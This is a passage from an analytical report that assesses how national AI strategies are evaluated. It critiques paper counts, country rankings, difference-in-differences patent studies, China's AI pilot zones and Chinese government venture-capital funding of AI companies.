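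Both views may be right, but about different people. Canada's chairs went to about 130 professors, who have permanent jobs, laboratories and often families in the country. The money gave them one more reason to stay. Most people who publish conference papers are students or company researchers, whom the program reached only indirectly, through a professor's grant. A good stipend doesn't match a first salary at an American company. If that is correct, the strategies probably slowed the loss of professors a little and did much less to keep their graduates. The evidence is thin, with no departure figures on one side and perhaps 16 people on the other.

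## Counts of papers and country rankings

Paper counts avoid the talent trackers' problem of small samples. Researchers in Canada published more than 6,000 AI papers in 2022, according to CIFAR's *AICan* (2023), a report on the strategy's results, while MacroPolo may have traced only 16 Canadian-trained researchers. Counting papers also takes little work, because the databases already exist. Governments often cite paper counts as evidence, either on their own or as part of country rankings that combine dozens of statistics.

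### What each count rewards

To count a country's AI papers, an analyst picks a database, decides which papers are about AI, and assigns each one to a country based on its authors' employers. Each step changes the count. A paper with authors in Toronto, London and Beijing can add one paper to each of three national totals, or a third of a paper to each. Some authors are hard to assign to one country. Ten of the active chairs on CIFAR's 2023 list have Google DeepMind as a second employer, so one paper may count for a Montreal university, an AI institute and a company with headquarters in London.

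A plain count of papers favors large countries and researchers who spread one result over several papers. Citations are a better sign that other people used the work, but they build up slowly and depend heavily on the data. In 2020 the United States led the world in citations of AI conference papers. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stanford's country ranking, puts India first for 2023. A change in the underlying data seems a likelier explanation than India overtaking the United States in three years.

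Counting only papers at top conferences adds a quality filter, since reviewers reject most submissions. But the conferences keep growing, and results based on small groups of papers fluctuate widely, as Canada's share of elite researchers did.

The newest measure is the number of notable models, meaning AI systems that the research group Epoch AI considers important. The United States produced 61 in 2023 and China 15, although China published the most papers. This count favors countries whose companies can afford large amounts of computing power. It comes closest to measuring what governments wanted after ChatGPT, but it reflects little of the work of the professors and doctoral students that most first-wave strategies funded.

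### Canada's 1,402 papers

Canada's three AI institutes published between 1,164 and 1,402 peer-reviewed papers a year in the strategy's second phase, against a target of 550 that they had passed before the phase began. ISED also found that Canada ranked second in the world in 2024 for AI papers per person. Neither result shows that the strategy had an effect.

When a professor joins an institute, the institute's total can include papers the professor would have written anyway. AI researchers everywhere were also publishing more.

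A country's share of papers can fall while its count rises if the worldwide total grows faster. The NeurIPS conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. A country with 100 papers in 2019, or 7.0% of the total, would have needed 187 in 2022 to keep its share. If its output had instead grown by 59%, the increase from the 880 papers the institutes reported for 2020–21 to the 1,402 in their best year, it would have had 159 papers, or 6.0%. Its government could then report a 59% rise in papers even though its share had fallen by 15%. This example isn't an estimate of Canada's own share, because the periods differ slightly and the evaluators had found double-counted papers in CIFAR's earlier data.

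A rank per person allows for worldwide growth, since every country's count rises together, but the evaluators gave no rank from before 2017. Canada built its strategy around research because it was already strong there, so one would expect a high rank with or without the strategy. The rank probably comes from CIFAR's *The Impact of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2024), which gives the same one and credits OECD data. A year earlier, CIFAR used another database and put Canada first in the G7 "in all years since 2019". That wording suggests Canada was not first in 2018, which would count slightly in the strategy's favor. But CIFAR had appointed only 80 chairs by the end of 2019, and many of that year's papers must have come from work that began before the chairs started.

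The institutes published only about a fifth of Canada's 6,000 papers, so the country's rank depends mostly on researchers elsewhere in Canada.

### Two targets and one result

Governments can choose from many AI rankings to use as targets. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indexes and lists others. Canada chose Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking and the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started and now publishes under the Observer's name.

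| Index | Target | Result in 2022–23 and 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | At least 4th in the G7 | 3rd: met |
| Stanford | 2nd | 3rd: missed |

ISED doesn't specify which group of countries the Stanford rank refers to, but a Government of Canada display panel from February 2024 lists Canada as fifth in the world and third in the G7. If the target also refers to the G7, Canada came third on both indexes, and it met one target and missed the other only because officials had set different targets for the two.

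Canada ranked lower in later versions. Taiwan News lists it eighth in the world in the 2025 Global AI Index, behind three other G7 countries, so it would only just meet the target of fourth. Stanford rebuilt its tool in November 2024 with 36 countries and 42 indicators. Adra's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes another version, apparently an earlier one, with 29 countries and 23 indicators. The rebuilt tool's top ten for 2023 included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan but not Canada, which was therefore at best sixth of the seven G7 countries.

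ISED blamed Canada's fall in the rankings on slow adoption and commercialization of AI by industry. Slow adoption can't directly explain the Stanford result, at least in the rebuilt tool, because the tool leaves out the share of businesses using AI. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include it, but the available surveys covered too few countries. Weak commercialization could still have lowered Canada's score through the investment figures.

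### How Stanford turns data into ranks

Stanford scales every indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. It then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each of eight groups, such as research or infrastructure, and a weighted average of the group scores. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and Stanford uses the median.

A country's score therefore depends on both its own results and the leader's. If the lowest country has no notable models, the United States scores 100 and China 25 on the 2023 figures. If the United States then doubled its total to 122 models and China went from 15 to 20, China's score would fall to 16.

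Multiplying an indicator's weight by its group's weight gives the most points a country can earn from it, out of 100:

| Indicator | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| AI laws passed | 4.4 |
| Internet speed | 3.7 |
| Notable models | 3.7 |
| Private AI investment | 3.6 |
| AI journal papers | 3.3 |
| AI conference papers | 2.4 |

A country can earn more points by having a national AI strategy than by matching the United States in notable models. In the 2023 ranking, France placed sixth, 4.4 points ahead of Singapore in tenth, but would have fallen just below Singapore without the points for its strategy.

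Stanford's index is partly circular as a test of strategies, because a country gains points for adopting one even if nothing else changes. Counting strategies is reasonable in an index meant to describe AI activity, but it becomes a problem when a government uses the index to show that its strategy worked. The effect on the ranking of rich countries is now small because most of them have strategies. It matters more for the years when they were adopting them, and for countries that adopt them later. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024.

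Real progress in research moves the score much less. Suppose Canada produces a tenth as many papers and citations as the leading countries, and a very successful program raises Canada's figures by 20%. The four indicators for papers and citations are together worth about 12 points, so Canada's score would rise by roughly a quarter of a point.

The Global AI Index is also partly circular as a measure of strategy outcomes, because government strategy is one of its seven categories. In an earlier edition, Saudi Arabia ranked first in that category and the United States eighth, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*. The United States leads the overall ranking, which suggests that a country can be strong in AI without a top strategy score.

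### Jumps of eight places

The Cour des comptes cited France's rise in the Global AI Index, from 13th in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025, as evidence that French measures to strengthen AI research and higher education were producing their first results. A jump of eight places in one year is hard to attribute to a program that started in 2018.

The auditors' dates also look wrong, probably by a year. Both Taiwan News and *Global AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary by the Slovenian company Comland, put France sixth in the 2025 edition. The jump probably came in the September 2024 edition. SecurityInformed (2024) reported that this edition added new indicators and went from 62 countries to 83.

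Other countries made even larger moves in that edition. Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th overall (Union of Arab Chambers, *Saudi Arabia Tops the List of Arab Countries in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The United Arab Emirates rose from 34th to 12th in research and from 39th to ninth in development (Middle East AI News, *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*, 2024). A rich country can hire researchers quickly, but papers take months to write and review, so changes in the ranking method probably explain a good part of these jumps.

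France's rise may still be partly real. The auditors found that the country had only one company building generative AI models in early 2023 and about ten within months. Scores in the middle of a ranking are also close together, so a country can improve slowly for years and then pass several others at once. But a small change in the ranking's weights can have the same effect, and it isn't possible to tell from the rank alone which happened.

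Stanford's ranking has similar jumps. Its November 2024 release put India fourth for 2023, with 25.54 points. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) then used fewer indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reported a climb from seventh place to third, with 21.59 points. India therefore ranked higher than in the earlier release despite a lower score, and its apparent climb began from a seventh place that the earlier release never gave it. Ranks from different releases shouldn't be compared.

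Missing data can distort scores even within one release. If Stanford has no figure for a country, it uses the median of all the countries, which raises the score of a country whose true figure is worse. If nobody has data for an indicator that year, Stanford drops it and gives its weight to the others, as it did in 2023 with exports of semiconductor parts. If the weight stayed within the infrastructure group, as the formula implies, the most points a country could earn for internet speed rose from 3.7 to 5.1. The gaps are largest in the early years, so those scores are among the least reliable. Canada adopted its strategy in 2017, which makes that year the most important baseline, but Stanford had data on Canada for only 60% of the indicators then, compared with 98% in 2023.

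### Rankings or a few plain series

Rankings have advantages. Someone else pays for them, and they treat every country the same way. A ministry can choose an easy target but can't adjust its rank. The Stanford rank was one of the few measures on which ISED reported a clear miss, whereas the institutes far exceeded most of the targets officials set for them. Ministers and journalists also notice a fall from second to third, while few would read a table of citation shares. Stanford publishes its weights, and Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) stresses that users can change them. Fattorini and colleagues also warn readers not to take the middle ranks too literally, and plan to add three- or five-year averages, which should reduce year-to-year jumps in rank.

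Using a ranking as a target, though, gives governments odd incentives. The easiest way to gain points on Stanford's index is to write a strategy or pass a law. When a country's rank falls, a minister still has to look at the indicators to find out why.

It would be better to track only a few indicators from the start. For a strategy like Canada's, they might be the country's share of the world's AI papers, its share of the most cited ones, and the share of businesses using AI according to the national statistics agency. Officials would have to choose the database and define an AI paper at the start, collect figures covering several years before the strategy, and recalculate the old figures whenever the method changed.

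Pelissari and colleagues offer a sensible way to choose indicators. For Brazil, they started from 56 candidates, narrowed them to 30 that the government could feasibly collect, and then checked which parts of the strategy each one related to. Thirty is still too many for a minister to follow, but the second step is useful for any country. For example, that check would remove internet speed from Canada's targets, because the AI strategy did not pay for faster connections.

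With a short list, officials may pick the series that already look good, and researchers who know that the government is counting papers will write more. Even a series free of these problems won't show what would have happened without the strategy. But ten or more years of consistent figures, beginning well before 2017, would at least show whether the trend in Canada's share changed after the funding began, and analysts could compare them with the same figures for other countries.

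## Comparing countries and cities with and without AI policies

**Difference-in-differences** is a standard method economists use to compare a country's figures with those of other countries. They take the change in a group that has a policy and subtract the change over the same period in a group that doesn't.

Suppose inventors in one country file 100 AI patents before their government adopts a policy and 120 a few years later. Inventors in a similar country without a policy go from 100 to 130:

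| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the policy | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Comparison country | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Estimated effect of the policy | | | −10 |

Both countries grew, the first by 20%, but the estimated effect of its policy is −10 because the country would supposedly have reached 130 without it.

This comparison relies on the **parallel-trends assumption** that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Analysts can't test this directly because it concerns a counterfactual, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If the comparison country had already gone from 70 to 100 in the previous period, while the other went from 80 to 100, the difference of 10 in their growth existed before the policy, so the policy can't have caused it. Matching trends in earlier years support the assumption but don't prove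 it, since something else may have changed in the same year as the policy.

### Patents in 42 countries

Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, applied this method to AI patents in 42 countries. They trained a classifier on patents that the US patent office had labeled as AI, then used it to find patents with similar text at other offices. This gave them about 1.57 million filings from 2006 to 2019. They took the policies from the OECD's database of more than 1,000 initiatives. They ran each description through a language model ten times and kept the policies it classified as national and AI-related at least seven times.

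Each observation is one inventor in one year, and the core of the analysis is this equation:

$$Y_{ijct} = \beta_1\,\text{AI Policy}_{jct} + \phi_{ic} + \lambda_{tc} + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

*Y* is the output of inventor *i* in country *j* in year *t*. "AI Policy" is 0 until the country's first national AI policy and 1 from then on. The term φ is a constant for each inventor, which removes lasting differences such as talent, and λ is a constant for each year, which removes changes common to all countries, such as better computers. The term ε is whatever remains. β₁ is the number of interest and corresponds to the −10 in the example above. For counts of patents, the researchers used an exponential version of the equation, in which β₁ can be converted into a percentage change. Their estimate of −0.095 means about 9% fewer patents, because *e* to the power −0.095 is about 0.91.

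The letter *c* stands for a cohort, which consists of a country that adopts a policy and comparison countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. Liu and colleagues excluded countries that already had a policy from the comparison group because they might still be responding to it. For example, if a Canadian policy raised Canadian output a little more every year, comparing France with Canada could make the French policy look harmful.

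After a country's first AI policy, its inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents than comparable inventors elsewhere. Filings per inventor rose in both groups, but more slowly in the countries with policies. The citation-weighted output of inventors in those countries was 37.5% lower. The share of novel patents, meaning those with no closely similar patent filed in the same year, rose by 2.8 percentage points from an average of about 26%.

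The study's largest estimated effect, on citation-weighted output, is also its least certain. The reported statistics imply a 95% range of about −61% to +1% for that effect, compared with roughly −15% to −2% for the number of patents.

### Robustness checks and the placebo test

Liu and colleagues reran the analysis in many ways. In one check they gave countries random adoption dates up to 1,000 times, and only about 3% of those runs produced a fall comparable to the real one. They also looked at military AI patents, in case the policies had led governments to keep more inventions secret, and found no significant change. Some of the other checks are less comfortable:

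| Version of the analysis | Patents per inventor | Citation-weighted output | Share of novel patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −9% | −37.5% | +2.8 points |
| Without the United States | −8% | not reported | not reported |
| Without China | −7% | not reported | not reported |
| Adjusted for GDP per person | −6% | −18% | +2.0 points |
| Different estimator for staggered policies | 0% | −16% | +1.0 point |
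| Placebo: patents outside AI | −9% | −33% | not reported |

Adjusting for national income removes more than half of the citation effect. A different estimator, which economists also use when policies start in different years, shows no fall in the number of patents, although the researchers describe this result as consistent with their main results. That version uses the logarithm of the patent count, which can distort results. But an ordinary regression on the same logarithm still shows a fall of about 6%, so the choice of estimator seems to matter more than the logarithm.

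The placebo test in the last row is the biggest problem. An AI policy should affect AI patents much more than patents for, say, door hinges. If both fall equally, something else probably slowed patenting in the countries that adopted policies. Liu and colleagues call most of the effects outside AI much smaller, but the coefficient in their table is −0.097 for the number of non-AI patents and −0.095 for AI patents. The non-AI estimate is not statistically significant because it is less precise, with a range of about −19% to +2%, not because it is smaller.

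The researchers suggest that a slowdown in AI could spread to fields that build on it. Some spillover is possible, but to account for the whole non-AI decline, the policies would have to slow patenting outside AI as much as in AI, which is hard to believe. If we treat the non-AI figure as the general slowdown and subtract it from the AI figure, the effect on the number of AI patents is almost exactly zero.

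Countries whose number of AI inventors was already falling relative to other countries were more likely to adopt an AI policy. Liu and colleagues therefore do not attribute a later shortfall of about 25% in inventors to the policies. They found no such earlier divergence in individual inventors' output, so the parallel-trends assumption is more plausible for that outcome.

The rise in novelty is the study's most solid result. It appears in every version of the analysis, though it shrinks to one percentage point in the least favorable one.

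### Which policy started the clock

The study counts from a country's first national AI policy, which is often not its AI strategy. Of the 25 countries with separate estimates, 12 have a starting date before 2017. For the seven countries in this group whose first-wave strategies the opening section compared, the list looks like this:

| Country | First policy counted | Year | Patents per inventor | Share of novel patents |
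|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Robotics Initiative | 2011 | −10% | +2.3 points |
| United Kingdom | Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | −14% | −1.0 |
| Germany | Strategy for Automated and Connected Driving | 2015 | −9% | −0.5 |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2016 | −8% | −2.0 |
| China | "Internet +" AI action plan | 2016 | +13% | +0.4 |
| France | France IA | 2017 | −5% | −1.1 |
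| Singapore | AI Singapore | 2017 | +2% | −0.1 |

None of these is the strategy itself. The American date is defensible because the government's 2016 research plan lists the robotics program among its earliest AI initiatives, and the share of National Science Foundation awards going to AI rose from about 7% in 2010 to 10% in 2012. The Canadian date is much harder to defend, because a directive on how government makes automated decisions gave professors no reason to stay in Montreal, and the CAD 125 million for research chairs came a year later.

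Novelty rose clearly in only one of the seven countries, the United States. Much of the gain across all 42 countries comes from a few large ones, since Japan (+6.5 points) and South Korea (+2.2) also had clear increases. The novelty estimate is negative in 14 of the 25 countries, although most of those estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Liu and colleagues found that patent output began to recover three years after a country's first AI policy. By the eighth year, patents in the top 1% by citations were significantly more common than in the comparison countries, though the total number of patents was still lower. But the data stop with patents filed in 2019, to leave time for citations to accumulate, so a country that adopted its first policy in 2017 contributes only that year and the next two. The recovery therefore can't be observed for any strategy launched in 2017 or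 later.

Among the 25 countries, only the American robotics program, which began in 2011, had reached its eighth year by 2019. The encouraging results at the end of the curve therefore probably reflect the work of American inventors in 2019. By then, American technology companies had spent years investing heavily in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and they might well have produced the same breakthroughs without the robotics grants.

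The comparison group also shrinks over time, since most of the 42 countries had a policy by 2019. Taiwan, Poland, Malaysia, Hong Kong, Ukraine, Greece and Bulgaria appear in the researchers' list of patents by domain but not in their list of policy budgets, which suggests that the researchers treated these seven as never having a policy. Taiwan accounts for about 86% of their patents. If these seven are the group without policies, then in the last year of data a country like France or Singapore is compared mostly with Taiwan, whose government adopted its own AI action plan in 2018.

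### A temporary dip or badly chosen projects

Liu and colleagues have offered two explanations for the fall in output, if it is real. An earlier version of their paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, emphasized misallocation, meaning that governments can't reliably pick the best projects. The later version has the same main estimates but emphasizes a temporary dip, in which inventors turn to riskier work that produces results later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

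Both versions use the same model of an inventor's choice. A safe project pays *w* for certain. A risky one costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and then pays *V*. The government adds a grant *G* for risky projects. The inventor takes the risk if *pV* − *c* + *G* is at least *w*, so the lowest probability at which it is worth trying is

$$p^* = \frac{w + c - G}{V}$$

Let *w* be 10, *c* 20 and *V* 100. Without a grant, only inventors with at least a 30% chance of success take the risk. A grant of 10 lowers the threshold to 20%. Inventors with a 20% to 30% chance now switch to the risky project, and each gives up one certain patent for about a quarter of a patent on average. The number of patents falls even though the grant has the effect the government wanted. Misallocation makes this worse if officials can't observe *p*, because some grants go to people with poor chances while some talented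 inventors get nothing and stay with the safe project.

The evidence for misallocation comes from American patents, which must disclose government funding. Before 2011, government-funded AI patents were 6 percentage points more likely than others to reach the top 10% by citations. After 2011 that advantage shrank to about 1 point, although the funded patents were as novel as before. Officials may have become worse at choosing what to fund, or they may have chosen as before while company laboratories improved so much that university work fell in the citation rankings.

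In the later version, which covers only 2011 to 2019 for this question, funded patents were about half as likely as others to reach the top 1%. The researchers now interpret this as a sign that governments support projects companies avoid. That would be more convincing if the funded projects also failed more often, as we would expect if governments were taking big risks. But a smaller share of the funded patents received no citations.

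The best evidence for the dip is the recovery from the third year, with the limits already described, and a pattern across countries. The number of patents tended to fall most where the share of novel patents rose most (a correlation of −41%). Differences in novelty would then account for only about a sixth of the differences in patent numbers. In several European countries, both measures fell. Liu and colleagues suspect that guidance and regulation got in the way there, but say this needs more research.

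The rise in novel patents also doesn't explain the dip in citations. Average citations per patent fell by 30%, while the share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points. Novel patents get more citations than others on average (about 19% more according to the later version's table, or 1.3% according to its text), so a larger share of them should raise the average slightly. Even if the additional novel patents had received no citations, the average would have fallen by only about 3%.

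Riskier work can explain part of a fall in the number of patents, because failed attempts produce no patents, but it can't explain why the patents that inventors did file were cited so much less. Misallocation of government money could in principle explain the fall in citations, but that money funds only a small part of AI patenting in most countries. A flawed comparison between countries seems the most likely explanation for much of the drop, especially since patents outside AI show nearly the same drop.

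### What patents miss

Most of the "AI patents" in this study have little to do with what people now call AI. Machine learning is the main subject of only about 3% of the American filings. The largest category is "planning and control", at 33%, followed by AI hardware, at 23%. The count includes a patent on a better controller for a factory robot but leaves out even a widely adopted method for training neural networks if it was published only in a conference paper.

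Patents per inventor can understate the effects of first-wave strategies, because most of them paid for university research. A professor who uses a new grant to publish papers and release code, instead of filing patents, appears less productive in these data. The results by type of policy are consistent with this. Policies aimed at universities and research institutes were associated with about 13% fewer patents per inventor, and policies aimed at the smallest firms with about 10% more. *Canada’s Deteriorating AI Position*, from the Balsillie Papers, describes patents as the tip of an iceberg, with proprietary algorithms, data, code and trade secrets hidden inside companies.

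Patents still have some value as evidence. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford center on the Chinese economy, found that the stock market values AI patents more highly than other patents in both China and the United States. It also counted 183,302 Chinese AI patents in 2023 against 48,197 American ones, but few people would accept that ratio of almost four to one as a measure of who was ahead in AI that year.

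The inventor data have another limitation. Liu and colleagues took the logarithm of every patent count in their sample, and zero has no logarithm, so the sample apparently includes inventors only in years when they had at least one AI patent. An inventor who files nothing for three years while working on an ambitious project would be missing from the data for that time. People who file their first patent after the policy also add nothing to the estimate, because the method compares each inventor with his or her own earlier record. Canada's strategy aimed largely to train such newcomers.

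### China's pilot zones

Researchers have treated China's "New Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zones" as a natural experiment, because the cities share a national government and most of its laws, and the zones started at different times. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, a translated summary from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the science ministry created seven zones in 2019 and four more in March 2020, and planned about 20 by 2023. Beijing's was the first, in February 2019, and Shanghai's followed in May, according to an appendix to *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance*.

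Two studies show how they go about it:

| | Company study | City study |
|---|---|---|
| Source | OwnYourAI | Peng and Cai |
| Sample | Chinese listed companies, 2015–2023 | 283 cities, 2010–2023 |
| Outcome | Digital technology patents, as a score | Index of urban resilience |
| Estimated effect of a zone | +0.084 | +0.038 |

The company study compares firms in 18 zone cities with firms elsewhere, before and after each zone began. The estimated effect is about a tenth of the average innovation score of 0.823. A second estimator gave 0.093, which is reassuring because the choice of estimator caused problems in the 42-country study. These figures come from OwnYourAI, a commercial site that summarizes research, so they deserve less weight than figures taken directly from the paper.

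*Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (Peng and Cai, 2026) applied the same approach to whole cities. Its resilience index combines several statistics into one number for roughly how well a city copes with shocks. An increase of 0.038 on this index is hard to interpret, unlike 100 additional jobs, and its size depends on the choice of statistics and weights, as with country rankings. Urban resilience is also only distantly related to the goals of the 2017 AI plan.

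#### Already strong cities

The ministry did not choose its cities at random. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studied Chinese policy trials since 1980 and found that most took place in favorable locations. In an earlier working paper with the same title, the share was more than 80%, with favorability measured by local economic development.

Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap between Beijing and a small inland city, but it overstates the effect of a zone if strong cities are chosen and would have grown faster anyway. If AI activity starts at 100 in both cities and grows by 10% a year in Beijing and 5% a year in the other city regardless of the zone, it reaches 161 and 128 after five years, and the method would wrongly attribute the 33-point difference to the zone. A check of earlier trends would reveal this problem if the gap in growth was an old one. It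 would miss a gap that opened in 2023, the last year of both studies, when the boom in large language models probably favored cities that already had the leading AI companies.

Wang and Yang also found that local politicians make an extra effort during policy trials but not when the policy goes national. During a trial, local governments spend almost 5% more in the related budget categories. A zone could therefore have a real effect in Shanghai that would not carry over to 283 cities.

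Companies can also move between cities. If a firm with 10 patents moves from a city without a zone to one with a zone, and each city started with 100 patents, the counts become 90 and 110. The estimated effect is 20 patents, although the national total has not changed.

#### Paying for patents

Chinese governments have subsidized patents directly, which can raise the number of filings without any additional research. Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way?*, evaluated those subsidies with a set of quality indicators compiled from Google's patent data, because a count alone can't show whether the additional patents are good. A reported increase in "innovation" has the same weakness if it is only an increase in the number of patents.

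Local support for AI firms also makes the effects of the zones harder to isolate. According to TechNode's *国家级人工智能试验区落户北京* (2019), a news brief on the first zone, Chengdu was offering AI companies subsidies of up to RMB 3 million in February 2019, about a year before it got its zone. Money from state investment funds may also have reached a city around the same time as its zone. The studies would count the results of these subsidies and investments as effects of the zone.

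*Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* offers some evidence to the contrary. It examines listed companies from 2011 to 2023 and links a related set of zones for AI applications to a decline in excessive low-value patenting in environmental technology. If that holds more widely, the zones did not simply produce low-value patents.

The subsidies may also have affected the results of the 42-country study. China's first policy in that study dates from 2016, so until then Chinese inventors could serve as a comparison group for American, Japanese and British inventors. Fast growth in subsidized Chinese filings would make it look as if AI policies had slowed down inventors in those three countries. Leaving out China reduces the estimated fall from 9% to 7%, so the subsidies may explain part of the fall, but clearly not all of it.

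#### Many outcomes, one policy

Researchers have credited the zones with more corporate innovation, more resilient cities, better environmental and social ratings for companies, and higher "new quality productive forces", a term from Chinese economic policy. These findings don't independently confirm one another, because they rest on the same twenty or so cities. If Beijing and Shenzhen did well in those years for some other reason, that would affect the results of every study.

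Researchers can also easily find an effect by chance. If the zones had no effect on anything and researchers tested 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Authors also know that journals prefer significant results. This doesn't prove that any particular study is wrong, and nobody appears to have measured how many null results on the zones went unpublished. But a favorable finding on an outcome as remote from AI as urban resilience deserves more skepticism than one on AI companies or AI research.

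A fairer test would compare the first zones with cities that the ministry picked later, using only data from before those cities got their own zones. Both groups passed the same kind of selection, so they should be more alike than Beijing and an average city. But the second batch came only 13 months after the first zone, too little time for most research to become a patent, and the last of those months fell in the pandemic.

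## Company and investment records

Governments also expected their AI strategies to produce new companies and help young ones grow. Analysts can study thousands of firms through company registers and investment databases without running a survey. The most detailed study based on these records covers China, where the state buys shares in AI companies.

### The Chinese state as an investor

**Government venture capital** means state-run or state-backed funds that buy shares in young companies. In China, a government agency usually manages the fund and can veto investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and contributions from state-owned companies and banks.

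In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined two commercial databases of investment deals with registration records for more than 80 million Chinese businesses. They found 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Most of this money is hard to follow because 73% of it goes to other investment funds first. A city's fund might put money into a provincial fund, which puts some of it into a private fund, which buys shares in a robot maker. The researchers traced these chains through up to four steps and connected more than 90% of the money to companies that make products or provide services.

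They identified AI companies by searching the registered business descriptions for keywords. These included "machine learning" and "facial recognition", but also "big data" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched, and the average one had produced less than one AI software product by 2023, so many of them probably do little AI. Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of these companies between 2000 and 2023. (SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, mistakenly has the money reaching all 1.4 million.)

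| | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Spread across the country, with more than their share in poorer provinces | Mostly in rich coastal provinces |
| Share of investment going to AI | 23% | 21% |
| AI software products before investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| AI software products by 2023 | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in products after investment | +507 points | +380 points |

The last three rows compare companies that received each kind of money with AI companies that received no venture capital. The figures for 2023 and for growth also adjust for a company's age and earlier output.

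Beraja and colleagues think government funds make up for missing private ones. Restrictions on moving within China keep many entrepreneurs away from the big technology centers, where private investors would find them. This is plausible, but many local funds are told to invest locally, so their spread across the country may be due as much to those rules as to any skill at finding neglected companies.

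State-backed companies had higher percentage growth partly because they started from a lower base. For example, a company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to 15 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The private funds' companies produced more in total, but the growth of the state-backed companies suggests that officials were not just choosing companies with no prospects.

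This evidence doesn't show that state money caused the growth. Competent investors pick companies that are likely to grow anyway, and 43% of the state-backed companies also had private investors. A count of software products leaves out sales and profits. The researchers also warn that the deal databases may overrepresent successful and well-known investments.

### A signal or just sorting

Both kinds of fund invested in 4,115 AI companies, and the state invested first in about 71% of them. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the state's investment is a signal to private investors. An investor in Shanghai may know nothing about a young company in an inland city. If officials buy shares in it, the investor learns that someone has examined it, and perhaps that it fits the government's plans.

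Private investors responded more to officials' choice of company than to state money itself. Among companies that received state money before any private money, private investors were 21 percentage points more likely to invest if the company's own local government had bought shares directly than if the money had come through an intermediate fund from another place. The difference was 23 points for companies with little software to show and 14 points for the others, which is consistent with investors relying most on the local government's choice when they know least about a company.

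But private investors could invest after the state even if they paid no attention to it. For example, if government funds usually invest in a company's second year and private funds in its fourth, when it has a product to sell, the state would nearly always come first. Officials probably also buy shares directly in the companies they know best and leave the rest to intermediaries, so companies that receive direct investment may simply be better. Some of the "private" money may also be public, since government funds invest in private ones.

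The 71% also covers only companies that received both state money and private venture capital. The other 5,508 state-backed companies, or 57%, had no recorded private venture capital by 2023. Only about 2,900 of the 9,623 state-backed companies, or 30%, got state money first and private money later.

Even a real signal might not benefit the economy. Private investors may follow the state because its backing brings contracts and favors, so that money goes to the companies with the best connections. Beraja and colleagues doubt that local favoritism is the main reason, because investors in companies with weak records responded similarly to local government funds and to government funds from elsewhere, but they don't rule out corruption. A better test would compare companies that a fund narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, but investment databases list only the accepted ones.

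### How much money was wasted

Nobody knows how much of the $184 billion was wasted. Beraja and colleagues consider the companies' growth hard to reconcile with theories of corruption and waste, but they also write that no one has yet shown whether the innovation justifies the investment.

If state money caused the entire difference of 6.3 products per company, it produced about 60,000 additional software products at roughly $3 million each. The cost per product would be higher if the companies would have written some of that software anyway, but the count leaves out the chips and robots that some of them make. The study gives no figures for the funds' profits, their losses on failed companies, or the private investment they may have displaced. It cites other research on the dangers of such funds, including work by Colonnelli, Li and Liu on political interference in companies' decisions.

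### Funds older than the plan

China's central government and some local governments started the first of these funds in the early 2000s, before the country's 2017 AI plan. Local governments set up an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018, encouraged by favorable central policies and competition among officials. Since 2019 the average has fallen to 115 a year because of slower economic growth and stricter rules.

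Chinese government investment in AI companies has grown steadily since 2015, two years before the national AI plan. The plan may have steered more of the money toward AI, but government funds put a share of their investment into AI that is only two percentage points higher than private funds' share. The study also doesn't test whether anything changed in 2017. It is therefore much better evidence about state investment than about the plan.

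### Counting AI companies

Other countries' evidence mostly consists of totals, and the definition of an AI company varies:

| Country | Reported result | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| France | More than 1,000 start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021 | Start-ups active in AI |
| United Kingdom | £23.9 billion in revenue from 5,862 companies in 2024 | Companies that sell AI products or services, even as a small part of their business |
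| Canada | 18 spin-offs | Companies that holders of the strategy's research chairs named |

#### France

According to the Cour des comptes, French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, and 16 companies worth more than $1 billion each include AI in what they offer customers. The count of 16 could include a payroll software company founded in 2016 that added an AI assistant in 2024, so it doesn't show how many new AI companies formed.

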